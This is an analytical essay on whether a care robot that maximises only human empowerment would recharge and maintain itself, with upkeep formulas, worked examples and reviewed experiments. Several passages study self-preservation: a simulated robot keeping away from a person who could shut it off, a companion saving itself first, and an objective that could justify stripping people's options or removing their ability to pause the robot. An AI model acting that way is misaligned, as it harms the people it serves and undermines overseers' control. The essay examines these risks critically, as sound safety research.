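# Robot self-maintenance derived from human empowerment, without a term for the robot itself

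## What does it mean for a robot to look after itself only for people's sake?

A care robot works in the flat of a woman who uses a wheelchair. It opens the heavy door to the outside corridor, which she cannot manage alone, and fetches things from high shelves. By mid-afternoon its battery is low. Recharging takes an hour at a dock in another room, and she has to do without its help while it charges. The robot could go now, wait for her nap, or stay until the battery dies. Most designers would want it to recharge sooner or later, but they can give it two different reasons to do so. They can include the robot's own continued operation in its goal, so that a flat battery counts as a loss in itself. Or they can leave the robot out of the goal, so that it recharges only because it cannot help her with a dead battery.

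Some proposals in robotics and AI safety have a machine maximise human empowerment, which is roughly the number of different outcomes that people can bring about. Such a machine needs no list of tasks or theory of what its user wants at the moment, because it keeps many options open and lets the user choose. In one version, the robot's own empowerment carries no weight, so charging, repair and self-protection are justified only if they add to or preserve people's options. This is instrumental self-care. It is not obvious that this is enough to keep a robot running, or that the robot would stay harmless, since the same objective might favour resisting a person who wants to switch off a machine that others depend on heavily.

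### Measuring options in bits

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced empowerment as a measure in 2005. *Keep Your Options Open* (Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, 2008) describes it as quantifying the options "available and visible to the organism". An option counts to the extent that the agent can reliably bring it about and then perceive that it has done so.

To turn this into a number, they treat the world as a communication channel. What the agent does goes in at one end, and what the agent senses a little later comes out at the other. If different actions lead to different sensations, someone who saw only the sensations could work out which action came before, so information has passed through the world. Empowerment is the largest amount that could pass, which information theory calls the channel capacity. Salge and Polani (2017), in *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics*,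 write the one-step version, in slightly different letters, as

E(s) = max over p(a) of I(A; S′ | s)

Here s is the current state of the world, A is the action, S′ is the sensor reading that follows, and p(a) is a distribution over actions, or how often the agent would take each one. I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing the action reduces uncertainty about S′. For a longer span, A is a sequence of actions and S′ is the sensor reading at the end of the sequence.

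Suppose the woman can reliably reach four rooms on her own and knows which one she is in when she arrives. If she chose all four equally often, the uncertainty about where she would end up would be log₂ 4 = 2 bits, or two yes-or-no questions. Knowing her choice removes all of that uncertainty, so the full 2 bits count. Other patterns of choice give less. Frequencies of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8 give 1.75 bits, and going to the kitchen every time gives zero. Her empowerment is the maximum over all these patterns, which is 2 bits. Now the robot opens the corridor door, and she can also reach the lift, the laundry, the courtyard and a neighbour's flat. With eight possible outcomes, her empowerment rises by one bit to 3 bits.

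Without noise, empowerment reduces to the logarithm of the number of distinct states the agent can reach, as *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) notes. *The Geometry of Empowerment* (2026) gives a short proof. Uncertainty about the outcome cannot exceed that logarithm, and the agent reaches this maximum by taking one route to each state and choosing among the routes with equal probability.

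Because empowerment is logarithmic, each extra bit means a doubling of the destinations a person can choose between. Four extra destinations add one bit for someone who has four, but only about 0.06 of a bit for someone who has a hundred. Chance also lowers empowerment. If a fault in the wheelchair's controller takes her to the kitchen or the living room at random when she steers for either one, and does the same with the bedroom and the bathroom, she controls only which pair of rooms she might end up in, and her empowerment drops to 1 bit. Similarly, a robot whose worn gripper opens the corridor door only on some tries adds less to her empowerment than a robot with a sound gripper, so wear lowers her empowerment before the robot breaks down.

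### Options that nobody uses

The formula depends only on what the agent could do. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, begin with the example of a corkscrew, which most people would say is better to own than not, even with no bottle to open. Salge and Polani describe an agent that prefers a spot from which it could jump off a cliff but never jumps, because jumping would leave it worse off. The distribution p(a) that yields the maximum is also hypothetical. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, use it only to score a state, not to predict what the person will do.

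So the open corridor door still adds its one bit even if the woman has not been out for a month, and the robot's charge still counts on a day when she asks for nothing. If the robot were scored on completed tasks, a flat battery on a quiet Sunday would matter only because of the tasks it expected on Monday. When it is scored on her options instead, it loses something as soon as it can no longer open the door. The objective therefore favors upkeep more than one might expect of a goal that leaves the robot out.

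A drawback is that empowerment also counts worthless options. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that an assistant maximising empowerment can choose an interface with broad influence over things irrelevant to any goal, even when another interface would let the person attain every goal they might hold. Their paper is not about upkeep, but applied to it, the result means that a robot could go to great trouble to stay in service for the sake of choices that nobody will ever care about.

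A second measure of human power takes goals into account. It appears in Heitzig and Potham's *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) and *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026). The robot considers a wide range of goals that a person might have, estimates how likely the person would be to attain each one if they tried, and combines the estimates into one number. It never guesses which goal the person actually holds. Someone who can attain any of k goals for certain gets log₂ k bits, so in the flat, with one goal per destination, both measures give 2 bits without the door and 3 with it. The measures differ once people make mistakes. An endless menu raises empowerment, but a menu that overwhelms the person lowers their power in Heitzig and Potham's measure. I think this is an improvement for a robot that serves real people, but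 it does not settle whether the measure is safe, and Ruiz-Serra and colleagues expressly do not claim that either measure is a safe objective by itself.

### Whose options count

The robot chooses its own actions under every objective discussed here. What differs is whose options it tries to widen.

A robot may widen its own empowerment. The channel then runs from the robot's motors to its sensors, and the robot seeks out states in which it can do a lot. Salge and colleagues point out that zero empowerment amounts to the agent's death, so such a robot avoids breaking down without any separate penalty for it. Quanta Magazine's *How to Build a Robot That Wants to Change the World*, an interview with Salge, gives the Roomba vacuum cleaner as a very rudimentary example, because it has to find its charger to keep acting on the world.

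Under human empowerment, the channel runs from the person's actions to her senses. The robot is now only part of her surroundings, like the lift. To compute the score, the robot needs a model of what she can do and perceive, which Salge and Polani admit is not a trivial problem.

A designer can also add the two together:

score = human empowerment + w × robot empowerment

The second summand is the self-term, weighted by w. Suppose the woman wants to get past a piece of furniture, and the robot can clear the way only by wedging itself into an alcove. Her empowerment would rise from 2 bits to 3 and the robot's would fall from 5 to 3, so the score would change by 1 − 2w. The robot goes into the alcove if w is below one half, but stays out and leaves her where she is if w is higher. Salge and Polani discuss such a sum, with a further term for the person's influence on what the robot senses, and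 ask whether the weights could be chosen in a way that isn't arbitrary. They also conjecture that a robot that maximises human empowerment alone might come to care for itself, given a long enough horizon.

If w is set to zero, there is no weight to choose. Heitzig and Potham's objective already has this form, since it adds up the power of humans and has no term for the robot's power.

### Terminal and instrumental value

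Something has terminal value if it counts for its own sake, and instrumental value if it counts because of what it leads to. A train ticket has instrumental value because it lets you make the journey, and it is worth nothing once the train has gone. When w is above zero, the robot's working state has terminal value in the objective, as well as any instrumental value it may have. When w is zero, the working state has only instrumental value, so it counts only if it helps people.

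To test whether a score includes a term for the robot itself, one can change the robot's condition, hold fixed everything that people can do now and later, and see whether the score changes. Suppose an identical robot in the corridor can take over without a gap. If the first robot's battery dies, the woman loses nothing, so a score without a self-term stays the same, while a score with one falls. On an ordinary day, with no replacement in the corridor, both kinds of robot might go to the dock at the same hour, and an observer could not tell which was which.

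Heitzig and Potham's 2025 paper contains a small demonstration of how instrumental value arises. In a simulated grid, a locked door stood between a human and a goal cell, and the robot was rewarded only for human power. In each of five separate training runs, it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and then move out of the way. The objective assigned no value to the key itself, which became valuable because the human could reach more cells once the robot had used it. Recharging could acquire value in the same way, and the 2026 paper lists protecting "its own existence and functionality" among the robot's expected behaviours. That is a hypothesis about upkeep, which the grid experiment did not test.

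"For people's sake" therefore describes where value enters a formula. It attributes no devotion to the machine.

Self-care also covers two very different kinds of activity. Self-maintenance keeps the robot working despite wear, empty batteries, faults and accidents, for example by docking, reporting a loose joint or keeping clear of the stairs. Self-preservation means acting to continue existing or operating, including against people who want to pause or destroy the robot. Few people would object to a robot that avoids the stairs, but many would object to one that hides its off switch. A score built from the woman's options does not by itself distinguish between the two kinds, because the corridor door stays shut whether the battery has died or her son has switched the robot off.

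### Four symbols

In the notation of Heitzig and Potham's 2026 paper, y is the woman's power, in bits, while the robot works, and x is her power when it does not. The difference, d = y − x, is her dependence on the robot, or how much power she would lose if it stopped working. In the flat, y is 3, x is 2 and d is 1.

Dependence doesn't measure how many options she has in total. Someone with y = 10 and x = 9 depends on the robot exactly as much as she does, because each has twice as many options with it as without it. If a replacement is ready in the corridor, d is zero. Because bits are logarithmic, the ratio of options with the robot to options without it grows quickly as d rises. In one numerical example, Heitzig and Potham set y to 100 and x to 90, and the dependence of 10 bits corresponds to about a thousand times as many surely attainable goals with the robot as without it.

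The last symbol, the discount factor γ, is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much the next step counts relative to the present one. The present has weight 1, the next step γ, the one after that γ², and so on. Over an endless future, the weights add up to 1/(1 − γ). If a step is an hour and γ is 0.5, the whole future, including the present hour, counts as much as two hours at full weight. At 0.99, the value in both the grid experiment and the numerical example, it counts as much as a hundred hours. Heitzig and Potham transform the bits before adding them up, to penalise periods of very low power, but γ works the same way in their formula as in a plain sum.

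When the robot with the low battery goes to the dock, the woman loses d bits of empowerment during an hour that counts in full. She benefits only in later hours, which γ discounts. A robot with γ at zero would therefore stay beside her until its battery ran out.

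## When does serving people require the robot to maintain itself?

Salge and Polani arrived at this trade-off between present and future help while looking for a way to weight the terms in their sum. The terms are human empowerment, robot empowerment, and the person's influence on what the robot senses. The last term rewards the robot for staying responsive. Ranking human empowerment first would remove the need for weights, but a robot can nearly always find some tiny gain in human empowerment, so it would never act on the other two terms.

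Salge and Polani start with a thought experiment in which a robot must either scratch one person or allow the destruction of every robot on earth. Read strictly, Asimov's laws require it to avoid the scratch. Salge and Polani are inclined to accept such a small harm because of what people would lose, not for the robots' sake. Without robots, nothing would carry out people's commands or protect them from injury, and people would have to do a great deal of work to rebuild the machines. These are all losses of human empowerment, but they would come later than the scratch.

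Salge and Polani therefore conjecture, but do not prove, that self-preservation and responsiveness might both emerge if a robot maximised human empowerment alone over "a sufficiently long temporal horizon". With a good enough model of the future, the robot could work out that it has to stay functional to prevent harm later.

Da Costa, Gavenčiak and colleagues make a similar claim in *Possible Principles for Aligned Structure Learning Agents* (2024), using active inference, a theory from neuroscience in which perception and action both serve to fit an agent's model of the world to what it experiences. A person's model also contains her preferences, and the worse events fit the model, the more harm she suffers. They suggest that a robot that wanted only to keep people from harm might learn to protect its own existence, since it has to exist to prevent harm. This is also a sketch, and they say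 that nobody has yet developed the agents it calls for.

Both arguments rest on the fact that a broken robot helps nobody. That alone doesn't determine when the robot should maintain itself, because a recharge, a repair or a detour around the stairs means less help for people now, and the danger it prevents may be small, remote or easy to put right.

### The upkeep condition

Suppose the robot must choose, at the present step, between upkeep and carrying on as it is. Upkeep reduces people's empowerment by c bits during this step. Carrying on doesn't reduce their empowerment now, but it raises by Δ the chance that the robot breaks down for good. If Δ is 0.02, skipping upkeep in a hundred such situations would lead to two extra breakdowns on average.

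After a breakdown, people lose d bits at the next step and at every step after that. With discounting, the loss adds up to

γd + γ²d + γ³d + … = γd/(1 − γ)

Upkeep prevents this loss with probability Δ, so it is worth its cost to people when

Δ · γ · d / (1 − γ) > c

Suppose a robot adds 2 bits, giving a person four times as many options as they would have without it. Recharging takes one step, during which the robot can't help, so c is also 2 bits. Recharging also cuts the risk of permanent failure by 0.02. At γ = 0.99, the person would lose 198 bits in the long run if the robot broke down, so the expected gain from recharging is 2% of that, or 3.96 bits. This is more than c, so the robot recharges. At γ = 0.9, with the same risk and the same need for help, the person would lose only 18 bits. The expected gain is then 0.36 bits, which is less than c, so the robot carries on with a low battery.

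This gives a number for Salge and Polani's "sufficiently long". If upkeep takes one step away from helping, γ must be greater than 1/(1 + Δ), or about 0.98 here. If the horizon is measured as the total weight of all steps, 1/(1 − γ), it must be longer than 1 + 1/Δ steps, which is 51 steps for a risk of one in fifty and 1,001 steps for a risk of one in a thousand. A robot's horizon can therefore be long enough for it to keep its battery charged but too short for it to have a rare fault checked.

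The time it takes to replace a broken robot matters just as much. Suppose a spare arrives five steps after a breakdown. People then lose d bits for five steps instead of forever. With γ at 0.99, those five steps carry a total weight of about 4.85, so the expected gain from recharging falls from 3.96 bits to about 0.19, a tenth of the bits given up to recharge. Even with no discounting, the gain would be only 0.2 bits. At γ = 0.99, recharging is worthwhile only if replacement takes at least 70 steps, or nearly three days if a step is an hour. The same robot would therefore neglect this risk in a building with a spare in the basement but attend to it on a farm that waits a month for parts.

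Putting the spare into service may itself reduce people's empowerment, as Salge and Polani's remark about rebuilding suggests. If it reduces it by 10 bits when the spare arrives, the expected gain from recharging roughly doubles to about 0.38 bits, which is still well short of 2 bits.

An ordinary flat battery is also a temporary breakdown, because somebody can push the robot to its dock. For the woman in the wheelchair, the robot adds 1 bit by opening the corridor door. If it doesn't charge, its battery will certainly die, and her son won't be there to move it for another 24 hours. Δ is now 1, and the expected gain from charging at γ = 0.99 is about 21 bits, while an hour at the dock loses her 1 bit. Charging is worthwhile for any γ above roughly one half. Everyday charging therefore needs a much shorter horizon than the one in the conjecture, which is needed when faults are unlikely or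 maintenance loses her many bits.

### Two simplifications

The calculation assumes that a robot that survives the present step works for ever. Real robots eventually fail, which reduces the benefit of keeping them running now. Suppose that after this choice the robot has a 1% risk of permanent failure at every step, whatever it does. At γ = 0.99, the gain from recharging then drops from 3.96 bits to 1.99, just below the loss from recharging, so the robot carries on without charging.

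To keep people from depending too heavily on the robot, Heitzig and Potham suggest adding to its world model a fixed chance, greater than 1 − γ, of becoming defunct at each step. If the failure is permanent, this cuts the calculated value of upkeep to about half or less. The robot would prepare people better for its absence, but it would also put less effort into maintaining itself.

The other simplification is to count every bit equally, so that losing 2 bits is as bad for someone who has 3 as for someone who has 30. Heitzig and Potham reject this. In their worked examples, the score for each step is minus one divided by the number of goals the person can effectively attain, so dropping to very few goals is much worse than dropping from many to fairly many.

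One of these examples is close to the upkeep problem, except that the permanent breakdown happens to the person. A robot can give someone a pill that would put them in a permanent coma. Having the pill gives the person another option, but they might take it. If the person can attain 100 goals while awake and one in a coma, and γ is 0.99, the robot provides the pill only if the chance of the person taking it at each step is below about v in a million. Here v is between 0 and 1 and reflects how well the person could reach the coma if that were their goal.

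The horizon affects both problems through the factor (1 − γ)/γ, which is about 0.01 at the horizon used in the pill example. In the linear condition, the highest extra risk worth running is this factor times c/d. In the pill example, the factor multiplies v/100². The rest of the difference comes from the score, which gives almost no weight to one more option on top of a hundred but heavily penalizes the loss of nearly all options. A robot with this score would take more care than the linear sum suggests to avoid a breakdown that left someone stranded, provided that the upkeep took only a little from a person who had plenty.

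### When dependence cancels out

In the recharging example, c and d are equal, because during an hour at the dock people lose exactly the help that they would lose in an hour after a breakdown. Dividing both sides of the condition by d leaves

Δ · γ / (1 − γ) > 1

How much a person depends on a robot does not by itself change when the robot should recharge. A robot that opens one door and a robot that a paralysed man needs for almost everything should recharge at the same point if their risks, horizons and replacement times are the same. The man would lose more if his robot failed, but he also loses more while it charges, in the same proportion.

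The same result holds for any score that assigns a fixed value to each level of power and sums the discounted values. Recharging and breaking down both take the person from y to x, so the drop in value is the same on both sides. Heitzig and Potham's score from the worked examples therefore gives the same answer as the plain sum of bits.

When the robot should recharge depends partly on whether its help is worth more now than later. A sleeping person can bring about very little, with or without a robot, so the woman loses almost nothing if the robot recharges during her nap. Suppose the robot adds 2 bits while she is awake, and she will fall asleep in an hour. Waiting until then saves 2 bits. If the delay raises the risk of permanent failure by 0.02, the expected loss is nearly 4 bits, and the robot should go to the dock now. If the delay raises the risk by only 0.005, the expected loss is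 about 1 bit, and the robot should wait. This is good behaviour in a care robot, and it doesn't require the designer to write a rule about naps.

### What the robot may charge for its upkeep

Upkeep can also take something from people other than the robot's help. The robot might occupy the socket that the woman needs for her wheelchair, or block the hallway while it runs a test, or call her son away from work to replace a part. The cost no longer rises and falls with d, so dependence stays in the condition. The most that the robot will take from people is

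c = Δ · γ · d / (1 − γ)

With Δ at 0.02 and γ at 0.99, the limit is 1.98 bits for each bit of dependence. A robot that adds 1 bit may take up to 1.98 bits from people for one step, and one that adds 10 bits may take up to 19.8.

The losses the robot would impose on a person can be alarming. Suppose she has 3 bits of empowerment with the robot and 1 bit without it, so d is 2. To reduce its risk of permanent failure by two percentage points, the robot would impose a loss of 3.96 bits, which is more than she has. It would therefore shut her in one room for an hour with no choices at all. By the standard of the sum this is correct, because it protects 2 bits in each of many later hours.

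Heitzig and Potham's score restrains the robot a little. In this example, the robot would take at most about 2.8 of her 3 bits to maintain itself. At a dependence of 10 bits, the most it would take is about 11 bits instead of 19.8. Beyond that, the maximum rises by roughly one bit for each further bit of dependence, so people who depend more on the robot still have to put up with greater losses to maintain it.

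Salge and Polani's scratch is a harm of this kind. It takes almost nothing from one person, while the destruction of all robots would take something from nearly everyone for years. If d is the sum of those losses and Δ is 1, the condition strongly favours the scratch. Most people can accept that, but the formula sets no limit on the harm, and as d grows, the same calculation justifies greater harms. The robot could also take away people's ability to pause or destroy it, so the growth of this harm is a problem for safety as well as convenience.

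### What the robot has to get right

The derivation assumes that the robot's world model includes its own failure, that its planning horizon is long enough to include the benefits of upkeep, that it correctly estimates how much it adds to human power, and that the measure of human power reflects its help. Upkeep goes wrong in a different way depending on which assumption fails.

A robot whose model contains no breakdowns will calculate Δ as zero and skip any upkeep that has a downside. This omission could easily be accidental. Salge and Polani note that computing empowerment requires only a short-term model linking actions to the sensor readings that follow, and such a model might predict how a door swings without including a battery. Adding a general chance of failure doesn't help if the chance is the same whether or not the robot charges, because Δ is still zero. The model has to connect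 charge, wear and falls to the robot's later ability to work.

It is hard to see how a robot would learn that connection from its own experience. Da Costa and colleagues imagine one that learns to protect its existence after observing that it must exist to prevent harm. A robot can observe its own flat batteries, but it can't learn from a permanent breakdown, so the data would have to come from the manufacturer or from other robots. A robot could also greatly overestimate Δ. It would then keep returning to the dock to avoid a danger that hardly exists, and people would lose its help.

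A robot can look too few steps ahead both when it computes empowerment and when it plans through future states. Salge and Polani's "temporal horizon" is the length of the action sequence over which they compute empowerment. They call it a critical limitation, because a robot would need a far longer one to allow for things that are bad for people in the short term but good for them in the long run, and longer sequences take far more computing time. With a three-step sequence, a robot with ten steps of charge left gives people just as many options as a fully charged one, so both get the same score. The discount factor is separate from this calculation and sets how much the scores of later states count. A robot that uses short sequences could still recharge in time if it also planned far enough ahead to find the state in which its battery was dead.

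Heitzig and Potham also use two horizons, each set by a discount factor. The first factor reduces the value of goals that a person would attain only after a delay, and the second reduces the weight of the person's power at later times. Only the second appears in the upkeep condition. If the first horizon is too short, help with slow projects hardly counts in d, and the robot undervalues itself even if it plans far ahead.

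In Da Costa and colleagues' proposal, the robot looks as far ahead as it estimates the person does. They admit this may not be what one wants, since she may later suffer from something she failed to foresee. For example, a robot looking after a small child who thinks no further than supper might let a slow fault develop in itself. When a robot serves several people, Da Costa and colleagues expect the longest horizon among those people to determine how far ahead it looks.

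A short horizon also causes trouble for a robot that maximises its own empowerment. *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (2025) points out that short-term and long-term empowerment generally lead to different actions. It also explains that death has an empowerment of zero because every action from a terminal state leads to the same state. The robot's breakdown therefore reduces its own empowerment to zero, but reduces the woman's only to x. This is why a robot without a self-term needs an estimate of d, while a robot that values its own empowerment can count a breakdown as a loss without knowing anything about her.

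That estimate is difficult because d is the difference between what people can do with the robot's help and what they could do without it, and the robot mostly sees the first. It can observe the second only while it is docked or broken, and people may manage better after a week than in the first hour, once they have arranged for a neighbour to come. A robot that has seen only the first hour will set x too low and overestimate its own importance. It will then accept upkeep that burdens people more than it benefits them. Heitzig and Potham warn of a related fault, in which training produces a "convenient" but inaccurate world model, particularly of human behaviour, and the robot falls into a kind of wishful thinking.

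The robot can also underestimate its own usefulness. Salge and Polani explain that uncertainty lowers empowerment whether it comes from real noise in the world or from errors in a poorly trained model. If a new robot cannot yet predict what will happen when the woman asks it to open the door, the options behind that door count for less in its calculation. Its estimates of y and d are then too low. In its first weeks, it may therefore neglect a repair that it would judge worthwhile after more training.

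The estimate is harder still with several robots. Suppose two identical robots are in the corridor, and either can provide the full 2 bits of help. Servicing both means closing the corridor, which deprives people of 2 bits. Each robot sees that the other would cover for it, sets its own d to zero and skips the service. If each has a separate 0.02 risk of failure, the chance that both fail at this step is only 0.0004, the expected loss at γ = 0.99 is about 0.08 bits, and they were right to skip it. But if their batteries come from the same faulty batch and would fail together, the chance is 0.02 and the expected loss is 3.96 bits. The service was then worth doing, but neither robot could have discovered this by considering only its own absence. Salge and Polani's thought experiment has the same structure on a larger scale, since people may lose little if one robot is lost but a great deal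 if all of them are.

Even a robot with a perfect model of its faults will neglect itself if the measure of human power leaves out what the robot does for people. In Salge and Polani's standard calculation, the person chooses her whole sequence of actions in advance and does not react to anything she senses. But people often react to the help they get. For example, a person may wait until she sees that a door is open before deciding whether to go through. A calculation that ignores her reaction can understate what the robot gives her, and therefore what she would lose if it broke down.

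Salge and Polani point out that the choice of her sensors in the model also determines which human capacities the robot will protect. In their two-dimensional simulations, the person senses only her position. Under that model, opening the corridor door in the flat would count fully toward her empowerment because it changes where she can be, but handing her a book from a high shelf would add nothing because she stays where she was. The robot would have good reason to maintain its wheels and the gripper that turns the door handle, but it would let the lift mechanism that raises its arm to the shelf wear out.

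## What have experiments with empowerment-driven agents shown about self-care?

Agents that maximise their own empowerment have avoided danger in several experiments without a separate reward for surviving. There is much less evidence about robots that count only people's options. Salge and Polani simulated one, Heitzig and Potham trained another, and both robots were helpful. But neither experiment included the robot's own breakdown, so the robots had no reason to look after themselves.

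### Keeping away from the off switch

Leu and colleagues tested a term for the robot's own empowerment on a physical robot in 2013. As Salge and Polani describe it, the robot's main job, which its builders hard-coded, was to follow a person through a room with obstacles. The robot also calculated its own empowerment across a map of the room and steered towards higher values, using a learned model of how its surroundings respond to its actions. Narrow gaps scored low because the robot could do little in them except drive forwards or back. The robot stayed clear of walls and avoided a narrow passage between it and the person.

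Not getting stuck is a mild kind of self-protection, but here it left the person worse off. If she had needed help on the far side of the passage, the self-term would have held the robot back, as it does in the alcove example when w is above one half. The robot could not take her loss into account because its model did not include her behaviour.

Salge and Polani then simulated a simpler version with a safety shutdown, which turns the robot off whenever it is too close to the person. They predicted the person's next three steps using 2,000 random paths. The robot's empowerment is zero inside the shutdown distance and already lower just outside it, because the person might step closer. A robot that moved to keep its empowerment high would therefore keep away from the one person who could switch it off. It could do this without tampering with a switch, and an observer might take its behaviour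 for politeness. With a better forecast of which way the person was walking, the robot could come closer without losing empowerment, as long as it stayed behind them.

The same shutdown rule has the opposite effect on the person's influence over what the robot senses. This influence is slightly higher in a ring at the shutdown distance, because the person can stop the robot there by taking a step. A robot that maximised this influence would stay close enough for the person to stop it. Salge and Polani point out that control over the robot's position is limited, so the robot loses whatever control the person gains. They mapped each measure separately for this scenario, so the maps don't show where a robot would settle if it followed both.

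### The companion that saved itself first

Guckelsberger, Salge and Colton (2016) combined three measures in a computer-controlled companion for a dungeon game. Salge and Polani report that the companion maximised a weighted sum of the player's empowerment, its own empowerment and its influence on what the player perceives. It looked two steps ahead and always took the move with the best immediate score. Enemies could kill the companion by shooting it, and in one version the player could too.

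In one scene, two enemies threatened the companion and the player at the same time. Nobody had written a rule for the order in which the companion should respond. It first got itself out of danger, which let the player take minor damage, then rescued the player, and finally dealt with the remaining threat to itself.

Salge and Polani suggest that this order of moves may well suit the player, who loses one life point but keeps a companion. This is the reasoning behind instrumental self-care, but the scene is weak evidence for it. The player had more health than the companion, and a player with one point fewer can still do nearly everything over the next two steps. A dead companion has no empowerment and no influence on the player, so two of the three terms in the sum would be zero. Almost any positive weight on those two terms would produce the same order. The player would need help in later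 fights, but those lie mostly beyond the two-step horizon.

A more informative version of the experiment would remove both of the companion's own terms from the sum and lengthen the horizon. If the companion still saved itself first, it would have to be doing so for the sake of the player's future. With the original two-step horizon and without those terms, it would have almost no reason to prefer either order.

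The companion also avoided narrow spaces, as Leu's robot did. It would not enter a narrow corridor when it maximised only its own empowerment, but it followed the player through when its objective also included its influence on the player.

In another scene, the player could kill the companion with an arrow. The companion never stood in the player's line of fire and tended to avoid the player altogether, because its world model treated all of the player's actions as equally likely, including the fatal shot. If a player had ten possible actions, such a model would predict a 10% chance of being shot at each step in the line of fire, or 19% over two steps, however friendly the player was.

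Guckelsberger and colleagues made the companion less inclined to flee by adding a "trust" assumption to the model, under which the player would never take an action that removed all of the companion's empowerment. Salge and Polani argue that the same assumption would let a real robot focus on actual threats instead of hedging against malicious or careless people.

Trust changes what the robot predicts but not how much it values its own survival, so the fix is fragile. A household robot that people switch off every night would soon collect evidence that people do take such actions, and if it updated its model on that evidence, it would start keeping its distance again. The designers could prevent it from updating the assumption, but then the robot would also fail to move aside for someone about to knock it down the stairs by accident.

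### Shelter without a reward for health

These worlds were small, and the companion's horizon was very short. *Scaling Empowered Agents* (Ji, Lin and colleagues, 2026) used a much larger world, Crafter, a survival game in the style of Minecraft in which an agent has to eat, drink, gather materials, make tools and fight enemies. The agent receives 1,345 numbers describing part of the world and chooses among 17 actions. Its objective is to maximise its own empowerment and does not involve a human.

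To estimate empowerment at this scale, Ji and colleagues measure how many different skills an agent can carry out from a given state. A skill is a way of behaving that responds to what the agent meets along the way. A classifier is given the state in which a skill began and a later state, and predicts which skill was running. If the predictions are accurate, the skills lead to recognisably different futures, and the classifier's performance gives a lower bound on empowerment in bits. A separate policy gets this estimate as its reward and learns to reach states from which the agent can carry out many skills. The later state is sampled after a random delay, with long delays less likely than short ones, so a discount factor sets the horizon. Because skills can react, the method avoids the fixed action sequences that limit Salge and Polani's calculation.

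Early in training, the agents learned to build houses at night, when enemies appear, and to make and use tools. Ji and colleagues list survival among the behaviours that theory predicted but earlier work had demonstrated only in simple experiments.

This result is relevant to a robot without a self-term because the researchers measured empowerment only over the agent's inventory, meaning the things it carries. They left out health, hunger and thirst because empowerment over health would mean being able to set it to many different values, and an agent might then learn a skill for losing health. The agent's health therefore mattered to the objective only because a dead agent can't gather or make anything, just as a care robot's battery would matter only because of what the woman can do with the robot's help.

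The choice also shows how a badly written term for the robot itself could go wrong. If a robot's own empowerment included its battery reading, the robot would gain from being able to drain the battery as well as charge it.

The comparison with a care robot is limited because the Crafter agents had a much stronger reason to survive than most robots with a purely human objective would have. When a Crafter agent dies, it loses everything its score measures and has no replacement. A breakdown of the care robot only reduces the woman's power to x, and a spare may arrive the same day.

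### Robots that count only human options

In Salge and Polani's simulation without a self-term, a laser beam blocks a person's way, and the robot can block the beam with its body without being harmed. They calculated the person's empowerment for each position of the robot. It was highest when the robot stood in the beam near the right-hand wall, so that the person could get past, and low when the robot stood right beside the person and got in the way. Where the robot was too far away to affect what the person could do within the time horizon, the person's empowerment did not vary with the robot's position.

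The robot loses nothing by standing in a harmless beam. If the beam slowly burned through its casing, the robot would have to weigh letting the person through now against being able to do so tomorrow, and we could learn something about upkeep from the simulation.

The flat part of the map is also a problem for self-care, because a robot that compares only the next few positions has no reason to prefer one spot there to another, even if one has a charger. Salge and Polani note that even the pull towards the beam appears only when the person is close enough to pass it. They also infer what a robot would do from a map of scores, which does not record a robot learning or carrying out the behaviour.

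Other researchers have since looked for ways to estimate human empowerment that need less computation. According to Heitzig and Potham, *AvE: Assistance via Empowerment* (Du et al., 2020) uses the variance of the final states reached through random behaviour. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (Myers et al., 2024) uses contrastive learning, which trains a network to tell matching pairs from mismatched ones.

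Estimating empowerment from variance alone could hide some kinds of wear. If the woman with the faulty wheelchair controller steered at random, she would still end up in each of the four rooms equally often, so the variance would be the same as before the fault, although her empowerment has halved. Similarly, a robot with a worn sensor might fetch the wrong one of two books half the time. The outcomes would be as varied as before, so a robot scored on their variance would have no reason to get the sensor repaired.

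The key-and-door experiment by Heitzig and Potham comes closer to a test of upkeep, because the robot learned its behaviour and had a long horizon (γ = 0.99). Every open cell counted as a possible goal. However, the main text mentions no way for the robot to wear out or be damaged.

Even with a battery added to this grid, the robot would have to keep working only until it had unlocked the door and moved aside. After that, the person no longer needs it, so d is zero and nothing is lost if it breaks down. A breakdown would do the most harm in the doorway, where the robot's body would block the person's path. A robot trained here might therefore learn to charge before setting out and then let its battery die in a corner, which its objective would not penalize.

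Heitzig and Potham (2026) analyse mathematically how such a robot would treat a pause button and a destroy button, but leave empirical validation to a companion paper. They also say the approach needs to be assessed with real people in large, safety-critical settings. Judging by the accounts of Salge and Polani and of Heitzig and Potham, none of these experiments tested whether a robot whose objective covers only humans would maintain itself when it could wear out or be destroyed.

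### What a test would look like

A small grid would do for a start. Suppose the door falls shut unless the robot holds it open, so the person keeps needing the robot. Once in each run, a warning light comes on. The robot can then spend one step being serviced, while the door stays shut, or carry on with a 2% risk of breaking down for good. Nothing else can damage it. These are the assumptions behind the upkeep condition, so for a robot scored on a plain sum of the person's bits, the condition predicts what should happen:

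| What the experimenter changes | Robot should carry on | Robot should go for service |
|---|---|---|
| Horizon, with no spare | γ = 0.97 | γ = 0.99 |
| Arrival of a spare, at γ = 0.99 | After 5 steps | After 100 steps |
| Dependence, if service takes 3 bits from the person for one step, at γ = 0.99 with no spare | d = 1 bit | d = 2 bits |

Dependence matters in the last row only because the loss from service is fixed at 3 bits and does not rise with d. The most informative comparison is with a second robot that has a large self-term. When a spare is five steps away, the second robot should still go for service, but the robot without a self-term should not. If the robot without a self-term also went, something other than the person's options would be causing its upkeep.

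The learning method could easily add noise to these results. Heitzig and Potham deliberately used a soft rule that favours better actions without always choosing the best one. With the setting they used, if skipping service made the robot's expected loss 10% larger, the robot would still skip it about 38% of the time. In more than a quarter of five-trial experiments, it would skip service in most trials, even though servicing was the better choice.

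Heitzig and Potham's constant learning rate of 0.1 handles rare faults poorly, because each new experience makes up a tenth of the estimate. Right after a breakdown, the robot would act roughly as if the risk were 10%, and after sixteen more visits without one, as if it were below 2%. They also give an exact method for small games that never return to an earlier state, which would fit this grid if each run had a time limit. An experimenter could use it to compute the correct behaviour, then measure how far a trained robot departs from it.

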